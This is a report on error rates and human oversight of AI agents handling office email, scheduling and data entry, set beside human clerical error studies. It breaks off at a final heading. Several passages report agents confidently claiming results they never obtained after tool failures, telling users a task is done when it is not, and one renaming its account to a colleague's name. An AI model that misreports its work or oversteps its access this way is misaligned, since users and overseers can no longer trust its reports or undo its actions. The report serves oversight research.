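# Human oversight of AI in email, scheduling and data entry: where errors arise and who should check

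## What makes a task precision-critical, and how errors are counted

Human oversight of AI means having people inspect, approve or correct what an AI system does. In office work, these systems are mostly agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. An agent sends the email or changes the calendar itself, while a chatbot would only suggest the wording. Most agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. People use agents for jobs such as answering messages, booking appointments and filling in records. These jobs depend on a few exact values, such as a recipient, a date or an account number.

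A task is precision-critical if one wrong detail makes the result wrong, however good the rest is. Summarizing a meeting usually doesn't qualify, because a summary can leave out a minor point and still be useful. Nor does a weak sentence in a draft letter matter much, since whoever edits the letter can easily fix it. But an appointment on the wrong day is wrong even if its other details are right. Similarly, *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) describes a record with one wrong required field as "operationally wrong", even if most of its fields are right. The same document often involves both kinds of work. For example, a letter can still serve its purpose if the opening paragraph is dull, but not if the second paragraph gives the wrong payment date.

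### One email and five places to go wrong

In an invented example, a clinic's AI agent handles the reception inbox. A patient, Anna Larsen, writes to ask whether she can move her check-up to "Tuesday 06/04/2027". The agent has to find her in the patient database, move the appointment, update her record and reply. It can make a mistake at five steps.

An agent can misread a request. For example, a patient may want to move her appointment only if her usual doctor is in on the new date, and the agent may miss that condition. Styles and Miller (2026) ran 24 language models through 690 simulated office tasks in *WorkBench Revisited* and describe a similar error. A model was told to book a meeting if a colleague had overdue tasks. It booked the meeting even though his open tasks were due that day and so were not yet overdue.

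An AI assistant may identify the wrong patient if the clinic has two Anna Larsens, or if its search tool returns only the first five matches and the right patient is sixth. Styles and Miller saw models treat a list cut off at five calendar events as complete and answer from it.

*Working out the date.* 06/04 means 6 April in Britain and 4 June in the United States. Here the weekday shows which is meant, because 6 April 2027 is a Tuesday and 4 June 2027 is a Friday, but this only helps an agent that checks the weekday against the date.

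*Writing the value.* An agent can understand the date correctly and still enter it in the wrong field, such as the one for her last visit. People do this too. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared a language model with a human worker, both copying findings from ultrasound reports into a database. Few of the human's errors came from misreading the medicine. A common error was reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not splitting them across the three fields the database required.

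*Completing or reporting the job.* The agent might move the appointment but not update the record, or do both correctly and then confirm the wrong day to the patient. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software jobs. On the longest chains, 219 of 855 runs failed, excluding groups of tasks that the paper's screen flagged as passed by no model. In 169 of the 219, the agent brought the system's data to the correct final state and failed only on the answer it returned. Two of the simulated systems account for 167 of those 169 runs, so the share is no guide to other settings, but an agent can clearly do the work correctly and still fail to report it correctly.

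Distinguishing the steps is useful because a check usually covers only some of them. For example, software that compares weekdays with dates will stop a booking for "Tuesday 4 June" if that date isn't a Tuesday, but it won't stop a booking with the wrong Anna Larsen.

### Silent errors and harmful side effects

A silent error is a wrong result that looks valid and raises no warning. If the agent books 4 June by mistake, for example, the error is silent because the date exists and the slot is free, whereas most calendar software would reject 31 June. Silent errors can also come from the agent's tools. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping-service agents, uses the term for plausible but wrong values that a tool returns in the middle of a job with no sign of failure, so the agent has no immediate reason to doubt them.

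Agents do notice some of these, but they notice open failures more often. In the experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of 374. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked properly. Subtracting that false-alarm rate leaves about 32 percentage points for plausible wrong values and 64.5 for error messages.

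An agent can also turn a loud error into a silent one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that in 6–26% of runs with a tool fault, the agent confidently asserted a specific result it had never obtained. The rate was highest, up to 38%, when tools returned partial data. When a tool refused access outright, the agent tended to admit that it had failed. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal-assistant agent in daily use and calls this behaviour "fail-plausible", meaning that the model turns the error into fluent text that the user has no reason to question. At the clinic, for example, the record system could time out and Anna Larsen would still receive a message saying that everything is arranged.

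Errors also differ in their effects. An agent that gives up and leaves the old appointment in place has left a task undone, but one that sends a patient's details to the other Anna Larsen has caused a harmful side effect, a wrong change that it introduced. Styles and Miller sort every task into correct, failed but harmless, and harmful, which can distinguish models with similar completion rates. In their runs, GPT-5.1 completed 60.0% of the tasks and Mistral Medium 3.5 completed 61.4%, but the harmful share was 18.1% for GPT-5.1 and 30.4% for Mistral Medium 3.5. "Harmless" is a judgement about the simulated office. A real patient who needed the new date can suffer from a task left undone, especially if the agent has told her it is done.

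### Counting errors

A field is one separately checkable value in a record or message. The clinic's job has perhaps ten: surname, first name, date of birth, patient number, appointment date, start time, doctor, room, type of visit and email address. The field error rate is the number of wrong values divided by the number of values inspected. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, which comes from a professional guideline for managing trial data, and by this measure people who key in data once have an error rate well under 1%. The task error rate is the share of whole tasks that end with at least one consequential error. A doubled space in the patient's surname would count only if it stopped the next search from finding her.

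Both rates depend on what the inspector counts. Garza and colleagues note that differences in counting alone can shift a reported rate by a factor of two or more. If the clinic's agent swaps the day and month in a date stored as one field, the record has one error in ten fields, or 10%. If day, month and year are separate fields, the same swap counts as two errors in twelve, or 16.7%.

A simple formula connects the two rates. Let *p* be the chance that any one field is wrong, and suppose that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Each field is then right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* fields are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. What remains is the chance of at least one error:

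1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that gets 1% of values wrong would make at least one error in about 9.6% of jobs with ten fields, since 0.99^10 is about 0.904.

| Field error rate | 5 fields | 10 fields | 20 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Measured results are sometimes very close to what the formula predicts. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) had several models extract seven kinds of detail from financial texts. (They work for Cleanlab, whose error-scoring method the paper presents.) OpenAI's GPT-5 got 94.9% of the fields right but got every field right in only 70.0% of the documents; the formula gives 69.3%. On a second set, with 56 categories of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right and every field right in 46.0%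 of the documents. If each category counts as one field, the formula predicts about 30%, so the errors must have been concentrated in fewer documents than they would be if they were independent.

Errors are likely to cluster because a confusing email makes several fields hard at once and one early mistake can cause others. If the agent picks the wrong Anna Larsen, the date of birth, patient number and email address will all be wrong. For a model that writes its fields in order, *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* gives the exact chance of a fully correct record as *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ, where each *q* is the chance of getting that field right given that all the earlier ones are right. This simplifies to (1 − *p*)^*n* only if the fields are independent and equally hard. The paper also notes that a language model bases each value on the text it has already produced, so a wrong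 early value can lead it to write later values that match the error.

Errors also carry forward through whole runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the faults in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original fault typically came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and in 74 runs the agents kept the faulty plan or belief and used it again. An AI model did the tracing and no human has yet checked a sample of it, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The study covered only failed runs, so it also cannot show how often such faults occur.

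For a given field error rate, clustering lowers the task error rate. With a 1% field error rate and ten fields per job, only 1% of jobs would be wrong if all the errors fell in the same few jobs, and 10% would be wrong if no job had more than one error. If errors were independent, the figure would be 9.6%, close to the upper limit. Wan and colleagues multiplied the models' success rates on single jobs and predicted that 41.4% of 20-job chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which examined only the last job in a chain and the earlier ones on which its result depended. They attribute the rest to correlated skill, since a model that copes with the early parts of a system tends to cope with the later parts. The formula is therefore a baseline for short jobs but a poor forecast for long ones. Clustered errors can also be hard to spot because they agree with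 each other, a problem that error rates don't measure. For example, if the details come from the other Anna Larsen's record, her date of birth will match her patient number.

### Forms of oversight

In approval before action, a person must agree to what the agent proposes before the agent carries it out. For example, a receptionist sees "move Anna Larsen to Tuesday 6 April, 10:00" and clicks yes or no. In review after action, the agent acts first and a person inspects the results later. The reviewer may check everything or only a sample, say one booking in twenty. A sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate but leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

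Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person approves its output before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant with that approval but unacceptable without it.

Another arrangement sends people only the cases that software has flagged as doubtful. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) defines the goal as accepting as many fields as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted fields below a chosen cap. Each field gets a confidence score and is either accepted or sent for review. Goh and Mueller describe companies that handle 1–5% of cases by hand this way and leave the rest to the model, though that is a vendor's account of its customers. This arrangement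 depends on accurate flagging, because a silent error with a high confidence score never reaches a person.

Some checks need no human judgement on each case. A programmed check is a fixed software rule that rejects or flags a value, such as a weekday that does not match its date. In double entry, two people or systems enter the same data independently, software compares the entries, and a person settles the differences. The catch rate of any check, human or not, is the share of wrong actions or values it stops. Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

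How much checking an action needs depends first on its stakes, meaning the loss to anyone if it is wrong and goes uncorrected. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, and warns that an average can mislead because most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic.

Whether a task is precision-critical also depends on reversibility, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo the action if they notice the error in time. The clinic can move a calendar entry back in seconds before the Tuesday has passed, but it cannot unsend a stranger's medical details. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the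 agent to its earlier state would have left the account under the wrong name.

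## Errors in clerical work done by people, and the checks that catch them

People also mistype dates and pick the wrong recipient, so an AI agent's error rate is hard to judge without a figure for people doing similar work. Many such figures come from clinical research, where staff copy patients' answers, test results and medical histories into databases. This work is much like office data entry, since staff read a value, decide which field it belongs in and type it there.

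### Copying a value and finding one

Garza and colleagues collected error rates from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled those from 84, leaving out extreme results. They compared four ways of getting data into a database. In single entry, one person types values from a structured form. Double entry adds a second, independent typing. Optical scanning uses software to read marks or characters from paper. In medical record abstraction, a person searches a patient's record for the facts a study needs and enters them. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula for independent errors to each pooled rate.

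| Method | Pooled field error rate | Range across studies | Ten-field records with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 0.14% | 0.04–0.33% | 1.4% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 0.04–6.50% | 2.9% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.02–3.58% | 7.2% |
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | 0.70–27.84% | 49% |

The error rate for abstraction is about 23 times the rate for single entry. Someone typing from a form only has to copy each value, because whoever completed the form has already decided what belongs in each box. An abstractor has to find the value first. A hospital record may contain a dozen blood pressures, and the abstractor must work out which one the study needs. Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin (*Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases*, 2008) used double entry to check several databases at one medical centre and found error rates from 2.3% to 26.9%. They traced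 the errors both to typing and to misreading of the original documents.

Garza and colleagues could not test this explanation because the papers they reviewed gave too little detail about abstraction. They also note that the studies measured accuracy against different sources, including the medical record, a second dataset and a repeat interview. A typed copy is easy to check against the form, but two careful readers of a long medical record can disagree about what it shows. Some of the 6.57% may therefore be disagreement rather than error.

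*An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* (Vlaminck, Cools and colleagues, 2020) allows a comparison of judging and copying within one project, a set of four trials of a treatment for intestinal worms. Technicians counted the eggs of three kinds of worm on microscope slides and wrote the counts on paper, and two clerks then typed the counts independently. Second readers re-examined 450 slides, and their counts differed from the originals by more than the permitted margin in 73 of 1,350 cases, or 5.4%. Each clerk typed six counts for each of 2,415 stool samples, and the two versions differed in 201 of these 14,490 counts, or 1.4%. Here too, the step that needed judgement led to disagreement about four times as often as the copying, although counting eggs is not the same as searching a medical record.

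The clerks made 28,980 entries in total, so if one of the two entries was wrong in each of the 201 cases, 0.69% of the entries were wrong. That is more than twice the pooled rate for single entry. The pooled rate may be too low. Few of the papers behind it were controlled studies, and Garza and colleagues expect that authors with low error rates were more willing to publish them.

The human error rate to compare an agent with therefore depends on its task. If it copies a patient number from a completed web form into a database, the fair comparison is single entry, at roughly 0.3% to 0.7%. Finding a new appointment date in a chatty email is closer to abstraction, but a five-line email is much easier to search than a hospital record, so the 6.57% error rate for abstraction would be too lenient a standard.

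### The same errors, counted differently

Other counting rules also affect these rates. Garza and colleagues note that some studies count a date as wrong unless it matches exactly, while others allow a window of several days. Studies also differ on whether to count empty fields, and whether a value typed once and copied by the software to several places counts as one field or several. Garza and colleagues suspect that authors tend to favour rules that make the rate look lower.

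The error rate for data entry depends on the unit used to calculate it. In a Danish study, *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012) entered the paper questionnaires of 200 hip-replacement patients into a database by single entry, double entry and scanning. Single entry produced eight errors on questions with tick boxes. The researchers counted each box as a field, so a question with three possible answers counted as three fields. The error rate was 0.04% per field, but the same eight errors give a rate of 0.17% per question and 2.0% per questionnaire.

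The gap between the error rate per field and the share of people affected can be larger still. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* (Shaffer, Doumbia and colleagues, 2018) describes a malaria study in which two clerks independently entered the paper records of 6,459 participants. The clerks' versions differed in 0.84% of about 5.5 million values, but 27.4% of participants had at least one difference. With about 847 values per person, the formula for independent errors would predict a difference in practically everyone's data. Far fewer participants were affected because the differences were heavily clustered, averaging 26 per affected participant.

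The rate of disagreement between clerks also varied by site. Clerks differed on 0.015% of values at a site in The Gambia and on 2.12% at one in Mali, about 140 times the rate, although all the sites used the same forms. An organization that wants to know whether an agent is more accurate than its staff should therefore measure its own staff's error rate, since a published average may be far from it.

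### Which values people get wrong

In the Danish study, error rates depended more on the type of answer than on the method of entry. The 21,608 tick-box fields produced eight errors with single entry and one each with double entry and scanning. Patients also wrote a number from 0 to 100 to describe their health. These numbers filled only 297 fields, one per digit, but produced two errors with single entry, one with double entry and three with scanning. These counts are too small to rank the methods, but all three had higher error rates on handwriting than on ticks.

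When the scanner could not read an answer, it stopped until a person entered the correct code. This happened for 20.2% of the handwritten numbers but for no more than 2.2% of the items in any other group. The low error rate for scanning therefore reflects the work of both software and people. Paulsen and colleagues recommend replacing double entry with scanning only for highly structured forms with tick boxes and numerical codes, and they exclude forms with dates.

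In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* (Hinchcliff, Just and colleagues, 2012), a research assistant printed the lung-function test reports of 100 patients and typed 11 values from each into a database, then typed everything again a week later. A program extracted the same values by looking for fixed patterns in the text of the reports. The typed and extracted data differed in six of 1,100 values, and the person was wrong in all six. Two of the errors were in patients' record numbers, two were in test dates, one was in a height, and one recorded a man as a woman.

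The assistant got 2% of the 200 record numbers and test dates wrong, and about 0.2% of the other 900 values. Six errors are too few to establish a general pattern, but even a few matter, because a wrong record number can attach a result to another patient, much as the clinic's agent might choose the wrong Anna Larsen. The program made no errors, but it was reading machine-printed reports whose layout had not changed in more than ten years, whereas patients' emails have no fixed layout.

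Free text also causes problems. *Clinical trial data integrity*, in Applied Clinical Trials, describes a comparison that found 950 errors among 229,152 values from a fertility trial (0.41%), mostly in text fields.

### Reading over, reading aloud and typing again

The simplest check is to compare what one has typed with the original. Researchers usually call this visual checking, and it performs badly in experiments. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to single entry, single entry followed by visual checking, or double entry. After training, each student entered 30 data sheets. The visual-checking group's data had about 31 times as many errors as the double-entry group's (2,958% more). The visual-checking group did not do significantly better than the group that made no check.

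Some of those errors were large enough to spoil the analysis. Two-thirds of the students in the visual-checking group got the wrong value for coefficient alpha, which describes how consistently a questionnaire's items measure the same thing. Alpha is normally between 0 and 1, and some of the students' values were off by more than 0.40.

Students checking their own typing may see what they meant to type. A related experiment avoided this problem by using errors planted in advance. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011) asked 38 students to correct a spreadsheet that differed in places from the paper forms. Each student checked 20 forms, with 680 values in total. The double-entry group typed the data again, and the software highlighted every mismatch. In the reading-aloud group, a trained administrator read out the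 paper form while the student followed on the screen.

Students who checked by eye left an average of 12.42 errors, compared with 1.14 for reading aloud and 0.47 for double entry. The paper does not report how many errors were planted, so the catch rates are unknown. Double entry left statistically significantly fewer errors than visual checking. Reading aloud, which only seven students did, had no statistically significant advantage over visual checking after correction for multiple comparisons, although the paper's abstract claims that it did.

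*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015) casts more doubt on reading aloud. Double entry was again the most accurate method. Reading aloud with a partner left about five times as many errors as double entry, while visual checking and reading aloud alone each left at least twice as many. Double entry was more accurate than visual checking in all three experiments, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than the first two suggest. It was also the slowest method in the 2015 experiment.

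The clearest catch rates come from a working registry, the Japanese Registry of Renal Transplantation. For *A comparison of error detection rates* (2003), Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues randomly divided 560 forms between two operators, who typed 104,720 fields and got 358 (0.34%) wrong. The researchers then tested reading aloud and double entry, with each check done either by the operator who had typed the data or by the other one. The last column of the table multiplies the original error rate by the share of errors that each check missed.

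| Check | Catch rate | Errors left per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 34 |
| Reading aloud, same operator | 39.9% | 21 |
| Reading aloud, different operator | 59.5% | 14 |
| Double entry, same operator | 69.0% | 11 |
| Double entry, different operator | 88.3% | 4 |

How well a check worked depended on both the method and the person doing it. Someone who misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7 may well misread it the same way the second time, so the two entries agree. This may be how six errors survived in the lung-function study, where one assistant typed everything twice. Double entry was more effective than reading aloud but took longer, at 74.8 hours in all compared with 57.9.

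Johnson and colleagues suggest that visual checking is so weak because it relies entirely on the person to notice that two values differ. With double entry, the person only has to retype the value, and the software compares the two entries. Retyping also forces the checker to read every value in the original, whereas someone checking by eye can easily glance down a screen of plausible numbers without reading them properly.

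Visual checking may still work better than the student experiments suggest, because participants working for course credit have less reason to care about the data than a clerk whose colleagues will use it. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30.0% for human inspection in fields other than data entry to argue that looking over scanned forms is probably less effective than programmed checks. If those rates are the shares of faults that inspectors missed, the inspectors caught between 70% and 84%, though this gives only a rough idea of how well a clerk would do in data entry.

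These results bear on approval before action. A receptionist who reads the agent's proposed booking and clicks yes is doing a visual check, or less than that if the patient's email is not on the screen. For approval to work like double entry, the receptionist would have to read the email and enter the date before seeing the agent's version. That would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so it makes sense only for a few important fields.

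Double entry catches an error only when the two entries differ. If both clerks misread a word in the same way, or the interviewer wrote down the wrong age, the entries match and the error stays. Likewise, if Anna Larsen gave the clinic the wrong date in her email, two people could copy it perfectly and she would still get the wrong appointment. Shaffer and colleagues report that their error rate fell to 0% once a supervisor had settled every difference between the two clerks, but this means only that no differences remained.

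### Programmed checks

Software can also reject a value without anyone entering it twice. The malaria study checked for duplicate records and used range checks, which set the lowest and highest acceptable values, and logic checks, which compare one answer with another. Such checks apply to every record, cost almost nothing to run and are not affected by fatigue. The clinic's software could reject a birth date in the future or an appointment on a day when the doctor is away.

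Validation checks cannot recognize a wrong value that is possible. If a clerk types a height of 167 cm as 176 cm, both numbers are well within the range for an adult, so only a comparison with the original will find the mistake. Goldberg and colleagues found that checks of this kind caught only a small part of the errors in their databases. The malaria study suggests the same. Its database had validation rules and input masks, which are templates that accept a value only in a set format, yet its clerks still differed on 46,190 values.

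A stricter rule catches more errors but also flags more correct values. If the clinic's software flagged every appointment more than three months away, it would catch some wrong dates but also flag many routine annual check-ups. Staff who see too many needless warnings start to dismiss them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Garza and colleagues warn that alert fatigue may make on-screen checks impractical in electronic health records, where warnings about a patient's treatment often have to take priority.

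The share of errors that programmed checks catch depends on the rules and on the errors people make, so it is hard to give a single rate. Comparing databases with and without such checks doesn't give a reliable rate either because, as Garza and colleagues point out, teams that program checks may be more careful in general. The malaria study used both programmed checks and double entry, which find different errors. A rule can flag an impossible age that both clerks copied correctly from the form, and double entry can find a possible age that one of them mistyped.

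### Emails to the wrong recipient

Data protection regulators publish the most visible figures on misdirected email. Organizations covered by Australia's privacy law must notify the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) of data breaches likely to cause serious harm. The OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) lists 170 breaches that organizations attributed to human error. In 71 of these (42%), someone had emailed personal information to the wrong recipient.

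Most of these breaches were small, with a median of one person affected. In 13 other cases, the sender failed to use the BCC field, which hides recipients' addresses from one another, and the median was 47 people.

Misdirected email has remained a common cause of reported data breaches. OAIC's *Latest notifiable data breach statistics for January to June 2025* counts 532 reported breaches of all kinds. *OAIC's notifiable data breaches statistic dashboard*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, attributes 44% of those caused by human error to misdirected email. The regulator's newest figures, from July 2026, bring the total for 2025 to 1,205 breaches, the highest since the scheme began in 2018, according to IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs*. That total includes cyber attacks, so it does not show that people have become worse at addressing emails. In Guernsey, misdirected email was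 again the most common type of reported breach in the second quarter of 2026, according to the data protection authority's notice *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026*.

These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many emails the organizations sent. Seventy-one errors would be about one in 141,000 if they sent 10 million emails in the second half of 2024, or one in 14 million if they sent a billion. The 42% is a share of the reported breaches that people caused, not the chance that a given email goes to the wrong recipient.

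The count of errors is incomplete too, because it leaves out misdirected emails that nobody noticed and, in Australia, those that seemed unlikely to cause serious harm. Guernsey requires organizations to report any breach of personal data, so the two regulators' counts are not directly comparable.

An organization could estimate its own rate of misdirected email by drawing a random sample of sent messages and having someone compare each address with the intended recipient. The sample would have to be large, because if one email in a thousand goes to the wrong person, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no misdirected email.

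## Tests of AI on names, dates and copied values

Language models make many of the clerical errors that people make, such as choosing the wrong contact or entering a value in the wrong field. They also make errors that a clerk with a calendar rarely would, such as being off by more than 100 days when adding 250 days to a date. Dates are the easiest of these values to test, because a program can generate any number of questions and mark the answers.

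### Working out which date the sender means

Suppose a patient writes on Monday 12 April 2027 to ask for an appointment "next Tuesday". She may mean the next day, 13 April, or Tuesday of the following week, 20 April. People use the phrase both ways, so the agent can't work out the date from the phrase alone. The agent must also count from the day she wrote the message. If she writes "tomorrow" late on Monday and the agent reads it on Tuesday, she still means Tuesday.

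Some developers give their models written rules for interpreting dates such as "Tuesday". Under the rules in *PACE* (2026), a project on hidden conflicts in users' requests, a model first works out the calendar date, using the reading most natural for an ordinary user. A booking request is invalid if that date has already passed. *MemFuse* (2026), which covers questions about stored observations, has the opposite rule for weekdays, so "Tuesday" means the most recent Tuesday. Each rule suits its purpose, since people book future appointments and ask about past events. But a patient who asks, "I missed Tuesday, so can I come on Tuesday instead?" means a past Tuesday and a future one, at least a week apart.

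The meaning of "next week" can also depend on the conversation. *An Empirical Approach to Temporal Reference Resolution (journal version)* analyses a scheduling dialogue in which one speaker asks, "How is the next week?" Counting from the day of the conversation gives 14–18 April, but the speakers meant 21–25 April. Long email threads cause similar problems. As *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a reader cannot put "on Tuesday" and "that Friday" in order without knowing which week each belongs to.

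### Day and month order

About 36% of dates (132 a year) can be read as two different valid dates when written in figures, because the day and month are different numbers no higher than 12.

Other dates in the same message can suggest whether an ambiguous date puts the day or the month first. *Kanana* (2025), a report on a bilingual language model, includes a sample answer in which the model converts a list of dates to one format. The list includes 12/31/2021, which must be month-first, and 31-12-21, which the model took to be day-first. It then read 01/02/2022 as month-first and 02-01-22 as day-first, so both became 2 January 2022. Guessing the order from the punctuation is reasonable, but the model didn't warn that 01/02/2022 could also mean 1 February.

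Anna Larsen's request for "Tuesday 06/04/2027" contains a better clue, because a program can work out the weekday of any date. The method that Iversen (2025), in *Using Simple Linear Models with Truncation*, describes counts the days since the Gregorian calendar began on Friday 15 October 1582 and keeps the remainder after dividing by seven. The sum for each reading is:

- 6 April 2027 is 162,341 days later, or 23,191 weeks and four days, so it is a Tuesday.
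- 4 June 2027 is 162,400 days later, or exactly 23,200 weeks, so it is a Friday.

Only 6 April fits, and the agent can book it without asking her.

The 132 ambiguous dates form 66 pairs, such as 6 April and 4 June. In six of these pairs, both dates fall on the same weekday. For example, 9 May and 5 September are both Sundays in 2027. A correct weekday therefore identifies the intended date in the other 60 pairs (91%). If neither date matches the weekday, the sender has made a mistake and the agent should ask.

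A program should do this check, because language models are unreliable at naming weekdays from memory. *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (2026), a paper on the traditional Chinese calendar, also tested models on the weekdays of 100 dates. Without step-by-step reasoning, all but the smallest models got between 34% and 84% right. Their wrong answers were mostly one day off and their answers were very short, which suggests that they were recalling dates from their training text rather than counting. If a model wrongly recalls 6 April 2027 as a Monday, it may reject the correct reading of Anna Larsen's email.

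Date benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can miss this kind of error. The grading instructions in *Date Fragments* (2025) accept any valid reading of an ambiguous date. That is a fair way to grade, but a high score doesn't show that the model would pick the date the sender meant.

### Date arithmetic

In *PRIMETIME*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025) used separate tests for reading dates and calculating with them. In the reading test, a model had to rewrite a date such as "Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45" in a standard format. In the arithmetic test, the date was already in that format and the model had to add 250 days. They tried eight wordings of the instructions for reading and nine for arithmetic, with 100 dates for each. The table shows each model's error rates with its best and worst wording.

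| Model | Rewriting a date: share wrong | Adding 250 days: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–11% | 3–12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10–18% | 0–29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8–30% | 15–33% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12–22% | 26–64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25–38% | 70–78% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the date formats were deliberately messy, so the rates are probably too high for a current model reading ordinary emails. However, Gaere and von Wangenheim left out dates written only in figures, such as 03/04/2024, so that every question would have a single right answer.

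The wording of the instructions greatly affected accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash added 250 days correctly every time with a plain request, but got 76% of the dates wrong with one of the wordings that included worked examples. Organizations should therefore retest an agent after rewriting its instructions.

Step-by-step reasoning can make just as much difference. In another of their tests, models had to say whether 250 days of preparation would fit before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.5 was right every time when the instructions asked it to reason step by step, and in 54–68% of cases when they did not. Guessing would give about 50%.

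Models that failed at adding 250 days to a date were typically off by more than 100 days. Range checks can catch many errors of that size, but they usually miss a date one day off.

### Time zones, clock changes and repeating events

London is usually five hours ahead of New York. But in 2027, New York's clocks go forward on 14 March and London's on 28 March, so between those dates the difference is only four hours. A 10:00 call in New York on 16 March is therefore at 14:00 in London. If an agent adds the usual five hours and puts the call in the calendar at 15:00, the London participant will arrive an hour late.

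*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) sorted 200 errors that the model Llama 3 70B made on questions about times in different places. In 48.2% of them, the model used the wrong offset from UTC for at least one place. Another 25.3% came from mishandling summer time, and in 22.3% the model had both offsets right but calculated the difference wrongly. Software with an up-to-date time-zone database would avoid all three kinds of error, provided the model gave it the right places. One person did the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain.

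Time-zone abbreviations also cause errors. *TCP* (2025), a test of planning under time constraints, describes a model that treated CET (Central European Time) as two hours ahead of UTC. CET is one hour ahead, and the summer version, CEST, is two. The model therefore gave a project's finish time as 13:00 GMT when the earliest possible time was 14:00. But people often write "CET" all year round, so the model's reading might be right in a real July email, and asking for the city is safer.

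Clock changes also skip some times and repeat others. In New York, 02:30 on 14 March 2027 never occurs, because clocks jump from 02:00 to 03:00. On 7 November, 01:30 occurs twice. Automated reminders and deadlines can easily fall in those hours, even though few people book check-ups then.

A repeating event needs a time zone as well as a time. If a call between New York and London is every Tuesday at 10:00 New York time, it will be at 15:00 in London on 9 March, 14:00 on 16 and 23 March, and 15:00 again on 30 March. If the London office set up the series at 15:00 London time, the New York participants must join at 11:00 on 16 and 23 March. Software can calculate either schedule but can't determine which office should have the fixed time.

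"Every month" is also ambiguous. Suppose a patient has an appointment on Wednesday 26 May 2027 and asks for the same slot every month. That date is both the fourth and the last Wednesday in May. In June, the fourth Wednesday is the 23rd, the last is the 30th, and the 26th is a Saturday. If an agent picks the wrong rule, the error may not be visible until June, when nobody may remember the original request.

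### Valid format, wrong value

Software can easily check whether an answer looks like a date, but a date in a valid format can still be wrong. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) measured format and correctness separately with 500 realistic requests, which GPT-5 Pro wrote and three people checked. GPT-5-nano gave an answer in a valid format for 95.6% of them and the right answer for 73.2%. The 22.4% difference consists of silent errors, which are wrong answers in a valid format. About half the requests involve clock changes, time-zone offsets or the international date line, so an ordinary inbox should produce fewer errors. The test covered only small or older models, and none of its eleven types of task involves repeating events.

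Telling a model which format to use can increase silent errors. With clearer instructions about the format and the rules of civil time, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, gave valid-looking answers to 97.8% of 10,000 computer-generated questions, up from 74.6%. But the share of right answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%, so the share of valid-looking but wrong answers rose from 33.8% to 62.0%. On the realistic requests, the same instructions raised the share of right answers from 28.0% to 45.0%, but the share of valid-looking but wrong answers also rose, from 26.0% to 55.0%. A format check would have stopped many of the errors made with the original instructions but very few of those made with the clearer ones.

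Models can also interpret a date correctly but give it in the wrong format. *Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language* (2025) tested how Llama 3.1 405B interpreted dates in requests for scientific data. The model did not follow instructions in 17% of its answers, often because it listed every day in a period instead of only the first and last. It clearly misread or miscalculated the dates in 3%. In another 2%, its answer was as reasonable as the official one, because "this spring" can start on 1 March or at the equinox on 20 March. A single score combining these categories would have made the model look much worse at understanding dates than it was.

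### Copying values from documents

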